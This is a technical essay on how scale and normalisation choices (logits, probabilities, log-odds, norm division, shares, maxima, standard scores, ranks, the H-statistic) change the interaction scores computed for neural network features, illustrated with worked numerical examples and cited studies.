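Singhvi and colleagues define the value function as the model's logits, but their text experiments normalise the output with both a softmax and division by the output norm. The softmax is presumably applied before the second difference is taken, since applying it afterwards would turn an interaction of (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5).

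### An interaction that leaves the predictions alone

In the "piece of cake" example, the logits for "passed" and "finished" were (6, 8) for the full sentence, (4, 6) without "piece", (3, 5) without "cake" and (2, 4) without either. The interaction in the logits, measured by the second difference, was (1, 1). The logit for "finished" is 2 higher than the logit for "passed" in all four versions, so the softmax gives the same probabilities each time, 0.119 for "passed" and 0.881 for "finished". The interaction in probabilities is therefore (0, 0), because the two words raise both logits by equal amounts and the softmax output doesn't change when all logits rise equally.

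Adding 100 to every logit changes the full output to (106, 108) but leaves the second difference at (1, 1), because the four added 100s cancel. The norm of the full output rises from 10 to 151.3, so the norm-scaled score falls from 0.141 to 0.009. Subtracting 7 from the original logits instead gives an output of (−1, 1) for the full sentence, which has a norm of 1.41, and the score becomes 1. Depending on the constant added, this pair can have any score from just above 0 up to 1, with no change to any prediction.

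The usual training objective does not determine the constant added to every logit. A language model is trained to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, and this loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have logits at quite different levels.

Dividing by the change from the empty input solves the problem if the constant added to the logits is the same for every version of the sentence. If the constant varies between versions, the interaction changes too. For example, subtracting 1 from both logits of the full sentence alone gives (5, 7) and reduces the interaction from (1, 1) to (0, 0), again without affecting the predictions.

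A safer repair is to centre the logits by subtracting from each output vector the average of its entries. All four vectors in the example then become (−1, 1), and the interaction disappears, as it does in probabilities. Centring cannot create an interaction because it is linear. If the effects of two features add in the logits, they also add in the centred logits. Centring may matter for the speech results of Singhvi and colleagues, who mention a softmax only for text. If their speech scores use raw logits, as their general definition of the value function implies, those scores depend on the level of the logits.

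### How the softmax creates interactions

The softmax is also nonlinear, so it can produce an interaction in the probabilities between features that simply add in the logits. The simplest example is a yes/no model with one logit z, where the probability of "yes" is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that each of two features adds 2 to the logit, whether or not the other is present. The table shows the results for three starting values of z.

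| Logit with neither feature | Probability with neither, one and both | Interaction in logits | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |

From a starting logit of 0, the first feature raises the probability by 0.38 and leaves little room for a further increase, so the second adds only 0.10 and the features look redundant. From −4, the first adds 0.10 and the second 0.38, so they look synergistic. From −2, the two halves of the curve bend by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the interaction is zero. The interaction in log-probability, shown in the last column, is negative from every starting point. This matters to anyone who measures changes in loss, since the loss is the log-probability with its sign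 reversed.

For small effects there is a simple approximation. Let a and b be the separate effects of the two features on the logit, δ their interaction in the logit, and p the probability before either is added. Then

$$\text{interaction in probability} \approx p(1-p)\,\delta + p(1-p)(1-2p)\,ab$$

The first term is the logit interaction multiplied by a factor that is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The second term comes only from the bend in the curve and is present even when δ is zero. It is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it. With p = 0.9, a = b = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the first term is 0.009 and the second is −0.018, so the interaction is positive in the logit but negative in the probability, at about −0.009.

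Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, studied what happens when the output is already close to its ceiling, which they call saturation. Their example is the function

$$f = 10\,\sigma(7x_1 + 6x_2) + 10\,\sigma(2x_3 + 0.1x_4)$$

in which σ is the sigmoid and each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. With no other features present, features 1 and 2 have an interaction of −4.96, while features 3 and 4 have one of −0.15. Inside each sigmoid the effects simply add, so both interactions would be zero there. Feature 1 has a weight of 7 and feature 3 a weight of only 2, yet feature 1 gets the smaller Shapley value, 2.51 against 3.73, because feature 2 can saturate the output without it. Chang and colleagues extend the point to any function with an upper bound, including the softmax.

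Chang and colleagues drop the negative interactions when adding up a feature's credit, which raises feature 1 to 4.99 and feature 3 to 3.81. That may suit a ranking of single features, but it doesn't work for studying interactions, because it discards some of the interactions one wants to measure. It also treats negative interactions caused by the final softmax the same as those caused by redundant features, which Chang and colleagues find in a function that returns the largest of several inputs and has no final squashing step. Measuring the logits as well helps to separate the two causes, because an interaction that comes only from the final softmax vanishes in the logits, whereas one that comes from redundancy inside the network remains. But measuring the logits doesn't remove the effects of saturating functions in the network's inner layers.

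### The norm of a probability vector measures confidence

Dividing by the norm is not useful in the same way when the outputs are probabilities. The previous section recommended it to cancel a constant that multiplies every output, but probabilities have no such constant because they always sum to one. The division also doesn't cancel a constant that multiplies the logits, since larger logits give more extreme probabilities. If the logits in the first row of the table were five times as large, the probabilities would be 0.5 with neither feature and above 0.9999 with one or both. The norm-scaled score for the two-entry vector of "yes" and "no" probabilities would rise from 0.40 to 0.71, although each feature's share of the logit would be unchanged.

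The norm of the probability vector measures how concentrated the prediction is. Its square, the sum of the squared probabilities, is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the model's prediction are the same. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, dividing the same raw interaction by the norm would give a score 224 times as high for a uniform prediction as for one that gives a single token probability 1.

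Ordinary predictions differ less in norm. If the most likely token has probability m, the norm lies between m and √m, because each squared probability is at most m times the probability itself. The norm is about 0.9 for a prediction with a top probability of 0.9, and between 0.1 and 0.32 for one with a top probability of 0.1. Dividing by the norm therefore enlarges the less confident prediction's scores by a factor of roughly 3 to 9 relative to the more confident one's.

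Dividing the norm of the interaction by the norm of the output is reasonable when the interaction is spread over the vocabulary in the same way as the prediction. Suppose that a model splits the probability of every word equally among four synonyms. Each entry of the interaction vector becomes four entries a quarter as large, which halves the norm of the interaction. The norm of the output also halves, so the ratio stays the same, as it should if the split means nothing. But if the interaction affects only one or two words in an otherwise diffuse prediction, the division exaggerates it.

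The softmax alone also limits the scores, but the division removes this limit. The length of a second difference of probability vectors can't exceed 2√2, or about 2.83. But if the full sentence gives a uniform prediction, while the ablated versions each give all the probability to one word, the score after division can reach about 500 for GPT-2. This extreme case is contrived, but milder versions can occur whenever removing words makes the model more confident, for instance because it gives a stock prediction for a row of padding tokens.

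The first and third rows of the table isolate the effect of the denominator. The raw interaction, measured on the vector of "yes" and "no" probabilities, has a norm of 0.395 in both rows. The full output has a norm of 0.98 in the first row, where "yes" has a probability of 0.982, and 0.71 in the third, where both answers have a probability of 0.5. Dividing the interaction norm by the output norm gives scores of 0.40 and 0.56. The less certain prediction scores higher only because its denominator is smaller, and neither row has any interaction when the output is measured in logits.

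### The correlation between loss and interaction

The denominator may partly explain why interaction scores rise with prediction error in the 2024 version of the work by Singhvi and colleagues. The result comes from an appendix on subword tokens, the fragments into which a tokeniser splits longer words. Singhvi and colleagues used German, Turkish and English text and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network trained to fill in masked tokens. Neighbouring tokens from the same word had lower STII scores on average than neighbouring tokens in general. They suggested that a fragment is easy to predict from the rest of its word, so adding it gives the model little new information.

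To test this, they computed the rank correlation between the model's loss and the STII. It was positive for pairs in general and higher for pairs within a word.

Besides the smaller norm of uncertain predictions, the softmax would raise the correlation even if uncertainty did not affect how tokens interact in the logits. When the model is nearly certain of a token with or without the ablated features, the probabilities barely change, which lowers the raw score. This probably happens with same-word tokens if they are as predictable as Singhvi and colleagues suppose.

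The loss doesn't track the norm exactly, however, because a model that is confident of the wrong token has a high loss and a norm close to 1. The denominator also doesn't obviously explain why the correlation is higher within words, unless confidence varies more among those predictions. The explanation from predictability may therefore be right, but the correlation can't establish it. Correlating the loss with the undivided interaction, and again with an interaction measured in centred logits, would show how much of the result depends on the denominator and how much on the softmax.

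### Log-odds

A third scale is in common use for studying one chosen answer. If p is the probability of that answer, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a yes/no model, the log-odds are the logit itself. With more than two answers, they are the logit of the chosen answer minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, so a constant added to every logit cancels. In the "piece of cake" example, the log-odds of "finished" are 2 in all four versions, so the interaction is zero.

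Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, allowed the output to be any single number and used the log-odds of the correct category in their experiments on image classifiers. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed them in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the log-odds of the correct token in 50 open language models. An interaction measured in log-odds is fairly easy to interpret, because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the paper on prompt sensitivity reports an interaction of 0.62 between "lay" and "eggs", which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.9.

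All of these papers except the one by Deng and colleagues argue that networks encode sparse interactions, meaning that a few feature combinations account for nearly all of the output. They compute an effect for every combination of features, which for a pair is the second difference with all other features removed. Whether these effects are sparse can depend on the scale used to measure the output. If each of ten features adds a fixed amount to a classifier's log-odds, only the ten single features have any effect on that scale. In probabilities, the curvature of the sigmoid generally gives all 1,023 possible combinations some effect, although many will be small. One condition in the proof by Ren and colleagues is that combinations above a certain size have no effect, and this classifier meets that condition in log-odds but not in probability.

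When there are more than two answers, log-odds can also introduce interactions that are absent from the logits. Suppose that three answers all start with a logit of 0, feature A adds 2 to the second answer's logit, and feature B adds 2 to the third's. The features don't interact in any of the logits, but the log-odds of the first answer are −0.69 with neither feature, −2.13 with either one alone and −2.69 with both, which gives an interaction of +0.87. Adding one feature lowers the log-odds less when the other is present, because the other has already strengthened a competing answer. The interaction is a real property of the first answer's odds, but it comes from competition between answers rather than from joint processing of A and B. The difference between two chosen logits avoids this problem but ignores every other answer.

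Dividing an interaction score by the size of the output's log-odds is a bad idea, because the log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, where the model is undecided. An interaction of 0.5 would get a normalised score of 12.5 at a probability of 0.51 and 0.11 at 0.99.

A paper's wording can also make it unclear which scale the scores are on. The model in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) adds up weighted interaction terms and then applies a sigmoid. The paper describes the weights as contributions to the probability of the disease, but they are contributions to its log-odds. A contribution of 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.98 only to 0.993. The choice of scale also affects scores for single features. For a model that is additive before its final squashing step, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature's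 Shapley value depends on the values of the other features on the probability scale but not on the additive scale.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Statisticians and psychologists met this problem long before anyone computed interactions in neural networks. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that when an experiment measures the probability of a response, the result is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, so the researcher must specify how the probability depends on that quantity. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research, where two experimental conditions can have purely additive effects on the strength of a memory and still interact in the probability of recalling it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, showed how overlooking this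 can lead to wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing.

An interaction is removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which the outcome is the exponential of a sum. A regression finds a significant interaction in the outcome but not in its logarithm. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that the affected cases include yes/no outcomes and scales with a floor or a ceiling, and probabilities have both. For this reason, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for plain differences, log-risk (the logarithm of a probability) and log-odds.

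Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study of lung cancer in which the sign of the estimated interaction depends on the scale. Relative to people with neither exposure, the estimated risk was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos alone and 43.1 for both. If the risks added, the last figure would be 30.9, and if they multiplied, it would be 221.3. The interaction, measured as a second difference, is +12.2 in relative risk and −1.64 in its logarithm. Only the departure from multiplication was statistically significant, so the positive interaction may be due to chance.

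The choice of scale followed from the study's purpose, which was to find out whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. On the additive scale, smoking causes about as many extra cancers among people exposed to asbestos as among others, so the data gave no reason for a special programme. Choosing a scale would be harder if the purpose were to learn how asbestos and smoking cause cancer because, as Berrington de González and Cox note, biological evidence for one scale over another is rarely available.

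No change of scale that preserves the order of the outcomes can remove an interaction in which one factor reverses the direction of another's effect. Berrington de González and Cox cite a form of hormone replacement therapy that was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. The "not impossible" example from the previous section has the same structure: adding "not" raises the output when "im" is present and lowers it when "im" is absent, and no increasing function of the output can make those two effects equal. A pure combination, such as the idiom that scores 1 with all its words and 0 otherwise, cannot be removed either, because no increasing function can make an effect of zero equal to an effect of one.

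Accepting only such cases would be too strict. Berrington de González and Cox point out that many important interactions would then be missed, and in a network, an adjective that triples the effect of its noun is worth knowing about. The opposite mistake is to search for a scale on which the interaction disappears. If two features each push a single output in a consistent direction, some increasing function always makes that pair additive, but the function may differ for the next pair and may have no useful interpretation. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of a cube root, which might remove an interaction but would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome is a volume.

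### The case for each scale

Loftus and the psychologists he addressed had to guess how memory strength turns into recall. Researchers who study neural networks can read the logits directly and know that the softmax function converts them to probabilities. It is still uncertain which quantity a study should describe.

Logits suit questions about processing inside the network, such as whether it handles an idiom as a unit. A language model normally computes its logits with a final matrix multiplication, which creates no interactions, so any interaction in the logits must arise earlier in the network. Centring the logits first removes their arbitrary overall level. However, a norm over the logits counts every word in the vocabulary equally. A rise of 2.3 in a logit adds the same amount to the norm whether it takes a word from a probability of 0.1 to about 0.53 or from one in a billion to one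 in a hundred million. Tens of thousands of words with negligible probability can therefore dominate the score.

Probabilities suit questions about behaviour, such as how much a combination of words changes what the model is likely to write next. They count each possible next word only as far as its probability changes, and they need no centring because adding a constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. Saturation is then part of the answer, since a second clue changes little when the first has already made the prediction nearly certain. It becomes an error only when a researcher takes the resulting interaction as evidence of how the network combines the two clues.

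Log-odds are a good choice when one answer matters, as in a multiple-choice test or a classifier, and when differences between confident predictions should remain visible. However, they can exaggerate those differences. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 2.20 added by a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, though few users would notice the first rise.

Centred logits seem the better primary scale for the linguistic questions that Singhvi and colleagues ask about text, because those questions concern how models combine words, not how confidently they predict the next one. Probabilities are still worth reporting as well, since they come from the same runs of the network and scoring them takes almost no extra computation. If a pair of words interacts only in the probabilities, the softmax produces that interaction.

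## Shares, maxima, standard scores and variance ratios

A researcher can normalise each interaction score using the other scores from the same input, rather than a property of the network's output such as its norm or total change. This takes no extra runs of the network. The table below applies six rules of this kind to invented scores from two inputs. Input X has three features, which form three pairs, and input Y has four features, which form six. The output is one number, so scores can be negative.

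| Pair | Raw score | Share | ÷ maximum | Min-max | ÷ root mean square | Standard score | Rank position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| X2 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| X3 | −0.2 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −1.39 | 0.00 |
| Y1 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| Y2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
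| Y3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| Y4 | −0.3 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.96 | 0.40 |
| Y5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.49 | 0.20 |
| Y6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.59 | 0.00 |

Y2 has a higher raw score than X2 (0.9 against 0.6), but five of the six rules put X2 ahead. The sixth, rank position, puts both Y2 and Y3 ahead of X2, although Y3's raw score is lower than X2's.

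### Shares

Let s₁ to sₘ be the scores of the m pairs in one input. The share of pair k is its score divided by the sum of all the absolute scores:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} |s_l|}$$

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) applies this formula to single tokens. Its measure, CC-SHAP, tests whether a language model relies on the same input tokens when it answers a question as when it explains the answer. Each token's Shapley value is divided by the sum of the absolute values, because the raw values depend on the size of the prediction, on the output without any input, and on the extra text that prompts the model to explain itself. The ratios lie between −1 and 1 and keep the signs of the Shapley values.

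Parcalabescu and Frank compute a set of ratios for each generated token in an explanation, then average the sets across tokens. They compare this average with the ratios for the answer, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine ignores the length of both vectors, so for an answer of one token the division makes no difference to the final measure. For the explanation, the division gives every generated token a similar weight in the average.

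Suppose the input has two tokens, which contribute 0.60 and 0.20 to the first word of an explanation and 0.01 and 0.03 to the second. Dividing each word's contributions by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which average (0.5, 0.5). If the answer depends equally on both input tokens, CC-SHAP is 1. Averaging the raw contributions instead would give a cosine of 0.91. The results differ because the division gives both words equal weight, even though the second word's probability hardly depends on the input.

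When applied to pairs, shares keep the signs and proportions of the scores within an input but discard their total. Multiplying all of Y's scores by 100 would leave its shares unchanged. Shares also ignore the effects of single features, so the absolute values of an input's pair shares add up to 1 even if the interactions are negligible beside those effects. The fraction of the total change in output that Dhamdhere and colleagues reported would reveal that the interactions are negligible.

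Shares also shrink as inputs get longer. If all pairs interact equally, each has a share of 0.53 per cent among the 190 pairs of a 20-token sentence and 0.08 per cent among the 1,225 pairs of a 50-token one. A study that pools both sentences would find weaker interactions on average in the longer one, regardless of how the network processes them.

Multiplying each share by the number of pairs brings X2 and Y2 almost level, at 1.13 and 1.08. This is the same as dividing each score by the mean absolute score. But it overcorrects when the additional words do not interact with anything. Adding two such words to input Y raises the number of pairs from 6 to 15 and the corrected value of Y1 from 3.6 to 9, while the plain share of Y1 stays at 0.60.

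Most studies estimate scores from a sample of contexts, so even non-interacting pairs rarely score exactly zero. If sampling error gives 190 such pairs an average absolute score of 0.01, they add 1.9 to the denominator, more than the 1.6 total for all the pairs of input X.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar division to context sizes. It averages the absolute interaction at each size over all pairs and then over inputs, and normalises these averages across sizes. In every network it examined, interactions were strong when few or nearly all other features were present and weak in between. The normalised values show how interaction strength varies with context size, so readers can compare that pattern between networks, but not the amount of interaction.

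Averaging over inputs before normalising gives more weight to inputs with large scores. Suppose one input has strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 in small, medium and large contexts, and another has 4, 1 and 5. Averaging first gives medium contexts a share of 12 per cent, which looks like a bottleneck. Computing the shares for each input and then averaging them gives 35 per cent, about a third, so no bottleneck appears.

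### Maxima and thresholds

A second common divisor is the largest absolute score in the input:

$$\tilde{s}_k = \frac{s_k}{\max_l |s_l|}$$

Ren and colleagues use this rule for the effects of feature combinations in their work on sparse interactions. They sort the rescaled effects of each input from strongest to weakest and average the sorted curves over inputs. They count a combination as salient if its absolute effect is more than 5 per cent of the largest in the same input, and regard the rest as noise.

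The threshold is 0.04 in input X and 0.15 in input Y, so a pair with a score of 0.1 would be salient in X but is noise in Y. The threshold also depends only on the largest score in each input. Five of Y's six pairs are salient, but if Y1 had a score of 12 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.6 and only Y1 and Y2 would pass. The interactions would look sparser even though the other five scores had not changed.

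Even with a low threshold, the discarded effects can still be important together. A thousand effects, each at 4 per cent of the maximum, would add up to 40 times the maximum if they had the same sign. Ren and colleagues argue separately that a few salient effects closely reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs. A study that borrows only the threshold should check whether this holds for its own network.

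Dividing by the maximum can also hide useful information about size. For five point clouds of motorbikes, Ren and colleagues show that the combination of the light and the front wheel raised a classifier's score by between 1.72 and 1.96. If this was the strongest combination in each example, all five values would become 1, and the reader could no longer see that the effect was large or that it varied slightly across examples.

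In one experiment in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) set the threshold by rank. They separated BERT's output into AND effects, which require all the words in a combination, and OR effects, which require any one of them. They did this twice from different starting values and kept the 100 strongest combinations each time. The two sets overlapped by only 21 per cent.

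Keeping a fixed number makes overlaps easier to interpret, because both sets have the same size. However, if fewer than 100 combinations matter, noise determines which others fill the remaining places, and this lowers the overlap. Some overlap also occurs by chance. A sentence of ten words has 1,023 combinations, so two random sets of 100 would overlap by about 10 per cent.

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score before dividing, so that every input has a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1. With absolute scores the formula is

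$$\frac{|s_k| - \min_l |s_l|}{\max_l |s_l| - \min_l |s_l|}$$

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a benchmark of 13 methods for producing heatmaps, which show how much each pixel matters to an image classifier. The methods give values on very different scales, and only some give negative values. Rescaling is meant to make the benchmark assess where a heatmap places its values, not how large they are.

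Taking absolute values discards the sign, and after the minimum is subtracted, a score of zero no longer means that there is no interaction. X3 and Y5 both have an absolute score of 0.2, but X3 becomes 0 because it is the weakest pair in its input. The subtraction also changes proportions. One of the benchmark's measures is the fraction of a heatmap's total that falls on the object, which covers 18 per cent of the image on average. If a heatmap has a value of 1.2 on an object of that size and 1.0 everywhere else, subtracting the minimum raises this fraction from 21 to 100 per cent. Most real heatmaps probably contain some pixels near zero, which makes the distortion small, but an input with only a few pairs is less likely to have a score near zero.

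Papers sometimes don't state which of these rules they use. *TokenSHAP* normalises its values in the last step of its algorithm but gives no formula, so a reader cannot tell whether a value of 0.2 is a share of the total or a fraction of the maximum.

### Root mean squares

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the maximum is too noisy a basis for comparison. They examine a test that randomises the upper layers of an image classifier and measures how much its heatmaps change. An earlier version of the test divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value. They accept this for display, where colours need a bounded range, but not for measuring distances between heatmaps.

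They argue that the maximum of a sample does not approach a fixed value as the sample grows. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Dividing by the maximum would therefore roughly halve the typical score when the number of pairs rises from 10 to 1,000, even if the distribution of scores stays the same. The maximum of bounded scores, such as probabilities, also tends to rise with the number of pairs, but it cannot exceed the bound.

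Estimates from the tail of a distribution also vary more from sample to sample. If n is the sample size, f the density of the distribution and x_p the value below which a fraction p of it lies, the variance of the estimate of x_p is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f(x_p)^2}$$

With 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.04 for the median and 0.30 for the 99.9th percentile. Binder and colleagues print the formula without the square on f. Their conclusion holds only with the square, because without it the formula would give estimates in the tail of a normal distribution a smaller variance than estimates of the median.

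Their alternative is to divide by the root mean square:

$$\frac{s_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} s_l^2}}$$

Dividing each heatmap's scores by their root mean square keeps signs, proportions and the meaning of zero, and gives every heatmap a mean squared value of 1. The root mean square varies by about 2 per cent between samples of 1,000 normal draws, and the maximum by about 11 per cent.

The advantage is smaller when a few interactions dominate, as they do in the networks that Ren and colleagues describe. Y1 alone accounts for 88 per cent of the sum of squares in input Y, so the root mean square is 1.30 and would still be 1.22 if all the other scores were zero. Y1 contributes 60 per cent of the mean absolute score, which is therefore less sensitive to a single large value.

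Dividing by the root mean square removes differences in scale but not noise. The mean squared difference between two heatmaps rescaled this way equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so it carries the same information as the cosine that Parcalabescu and Frank use. If the heatmaps are unrelated and their values average zero, the difference is 2. Binder and colleagues found that some gradient-based methods came close to this value after randomisation. A method may do so because it responds to changes in the network, or only because its heatmaps are noisy, and no rescaling can distinguish the two.

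### Standard scores

A standard score subtracts the mean score of the input and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_k = \frac{s_k - \bar{s}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}(s_l - \bar{s})^2}}$$

In the 2024 version of their work, Singhvi and colleagues tested image classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 small colour photographs. They standardised outputs separately for each image because, they said, the level of interaction varies between images. They don't say which outputs they standardised, but this reason suggests they meant the interaction scores.

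If the scores are standardised separately for each image, every image ends up with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores would then not show that a classifier combines pixels strongly in cluttered photographs and almost additively in plain ones. Singhvi and colleagues mainly compare pixels within images, reporting, for example, that pixels near the edge of an object interact less with their neighbours than other pixels do. Standardising cannot reverse such a difference within an image. But the scores could not show whether the digit classifier relies on interactions more than the photograph classifier does.

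Standardising can also change the size of a difference between groups of pixels. Suppose that edge pixels have a raw score of 1 and all others a score of 2, in every image. If half the pixels in an image are edge pixels, the standard scores are −1 for edge pixels and +1 for the others. If a tenth are edge pixels, the scores are −3 and +0.33. The gap grows from 2 to 3.33 only because the second image has a smaller share of edge pixels.

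Binder and colleagues reject the standard deviation for heatmaps because a heatmap's mean has no particular meaning, whereas zero stands for a pixel that does not contribute. The same objection applies to interaction scores, because a standard score only measures how a pair compares with the average pair in its input. Y3, for example, has a raw score of +0.5 but a standard score of −0.22, so its interaction appears negative.

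The description could also mean that Singhvi and colleagues standardised the logits for each image. If they used the full image's mean and standard deviation for all its ablated versions, the mean would cancel out of every second difference. Dividing by the standard deviation would then be the same, up to a constant, as dividing by the norm of the centred logits. Standardising each ablated version with its own mean and standard deviation would be riskier, because the divisor would change between versions, which can create interactions between features whose effects only add.

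### Ranks

Ranking replaces each score with its place in an ordered list. In the table, r is the rank of a pair by absolute score within its input, and the rank position is

$$\frac{m - r}{m - 1}$$

The strongest pair gets 1 and the weakest gets 0. Ranks are robust because they keep only the order of the scores. Y1 would have the same rank if its score were 300, and any increasing transformation of the absolute scores leaves every rank unchanged.

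This protection applies only to scores that are ranked together. Singhvi and colleagues compute Spearman correlations by ranking pairs from many inputs in one list, so pairs from an input with a large output can still take the top ranks. Ranking the pairs within each input first prevents this, but treats the strongest pair in every input as equally strong. If no features in an input interact, the scores are only noise, but the highest-scoring pair still gets a 1.

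The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how ranks can exaggerate small differences. They ranked heatmap methods by how often the highest value fell inside a box around the object, and compared the rankings between eight classifiers. The average rank correlation was 0.35, and they conclude that rankings transfer only weakly. But on ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so differences of one or two percentage points decided much of the ranking. Such small differences can lower the correlation as much as large ones.

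Noise also pushes rank correlations towards zero, as Binder and colleagues prove for heatmaps. A weak correlation between interaction scores and syntactic distance could therefore mean that the network makes little use of syntax, or that the scores were estimated from too few samples to be accurate.

### The H-statistic

The H-statistic measures interactions over a whole dataset, so it cannot be added to the table of single inputs. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, base it on partial dependence, the average prediction of a model when one or two features have fixed values and the other features take the values found in the data. Let Fⱼ and Fₖ be the partial dependence on features j and k separately, and Fⱼₖ the partial dependence on both, each shifted to have a mean of zero. For n data points,

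$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects, and the denominator measures the variation in the joint effect. H keeps their proportion but discards their size and the sign of the interaction. DI has a similar denominator, the joint contribution of the pair.

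Suppose two independent features each take the values −1 and +1 equally often, and their joint effect is axⱼ + bxₖ + cxⱼxₖ. The numerator is then proportional to c² and the denominator to a² + b² + c². The table compares a pair of features that strongly affects the model's output with a pair that barely affects it.

| Pair | a | b | c | H² | H | Unnormalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
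| Unimportant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The unimportant pair has the higher H, although its interaction is less than a thirtieth as large. *REPID* (2022) attributes this to the separate effects of the two features, which cancel in the numerator but remain in the denominator. Weak separate effects therefore raise H. If the whole joint effect is close to zero, small errors can also change the ratio a lot, and *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns that two irrelevant features can get a high H for this reason.

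This has happened on a standard test problem with ten features, of which only five affect the outcome and only x₁ and x₂ interact. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), the H-statistic for a boosted tree model was highest for the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), although none of these four features affects the outcome, and it failed to identify the pair (x₁, x₂). *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) used the same problem with a random forest. H identified the true pair but was also high for many pairs of irrelevant features.

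Most of these false interactions disappeared when that paper left out the denominator. The unnormalised score is the square root of the average squared term in the numerator, and it is in the units of the prediction. *h2 pairwise*, a documentation page for the hstats software package, recommends it for comparing pairs because the denominator of H differs from pair to pair. As another safeguard, Friedman and Popescu had suggested testing only features that matter to the model overall. This helps with irrelevant features, but among the remaining pairs, H is still biased towards those with weak separate effects.

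Leaving out the denominator does not prevent spurious interactions when features are correlated. In the random forest experiment, when x₄ and x₅ were made to correlate, the unnormalised score showed a moderate interaction between them that did not exist. Partial dependence combines values that may never occur together in the data, and a model's predictions for such combinations can be arbitrary.

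Correlation between features can also raise H above 1. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* gives the range of H as 0 to 1, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that it has no definite upper limit. For example, suppose two features are always equal in the data and take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a model outputs 3 when exactly one of them is 0 and otherwise outputs 0. The output is then 0 for every data point, so the denominator is zero. The separate effects are not zero, because they average over combinations such as 0 and 2, which never occur in the data. The numerator is therefore positive and H is infinite.

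Even values between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret because, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out, nobody has established which values count as high or low. In one of the banking examples, the highest H among six features was 0.535, and a plot of the joint effect confirmed a strong interaction. The overview recommends checking such plots before relying on H.

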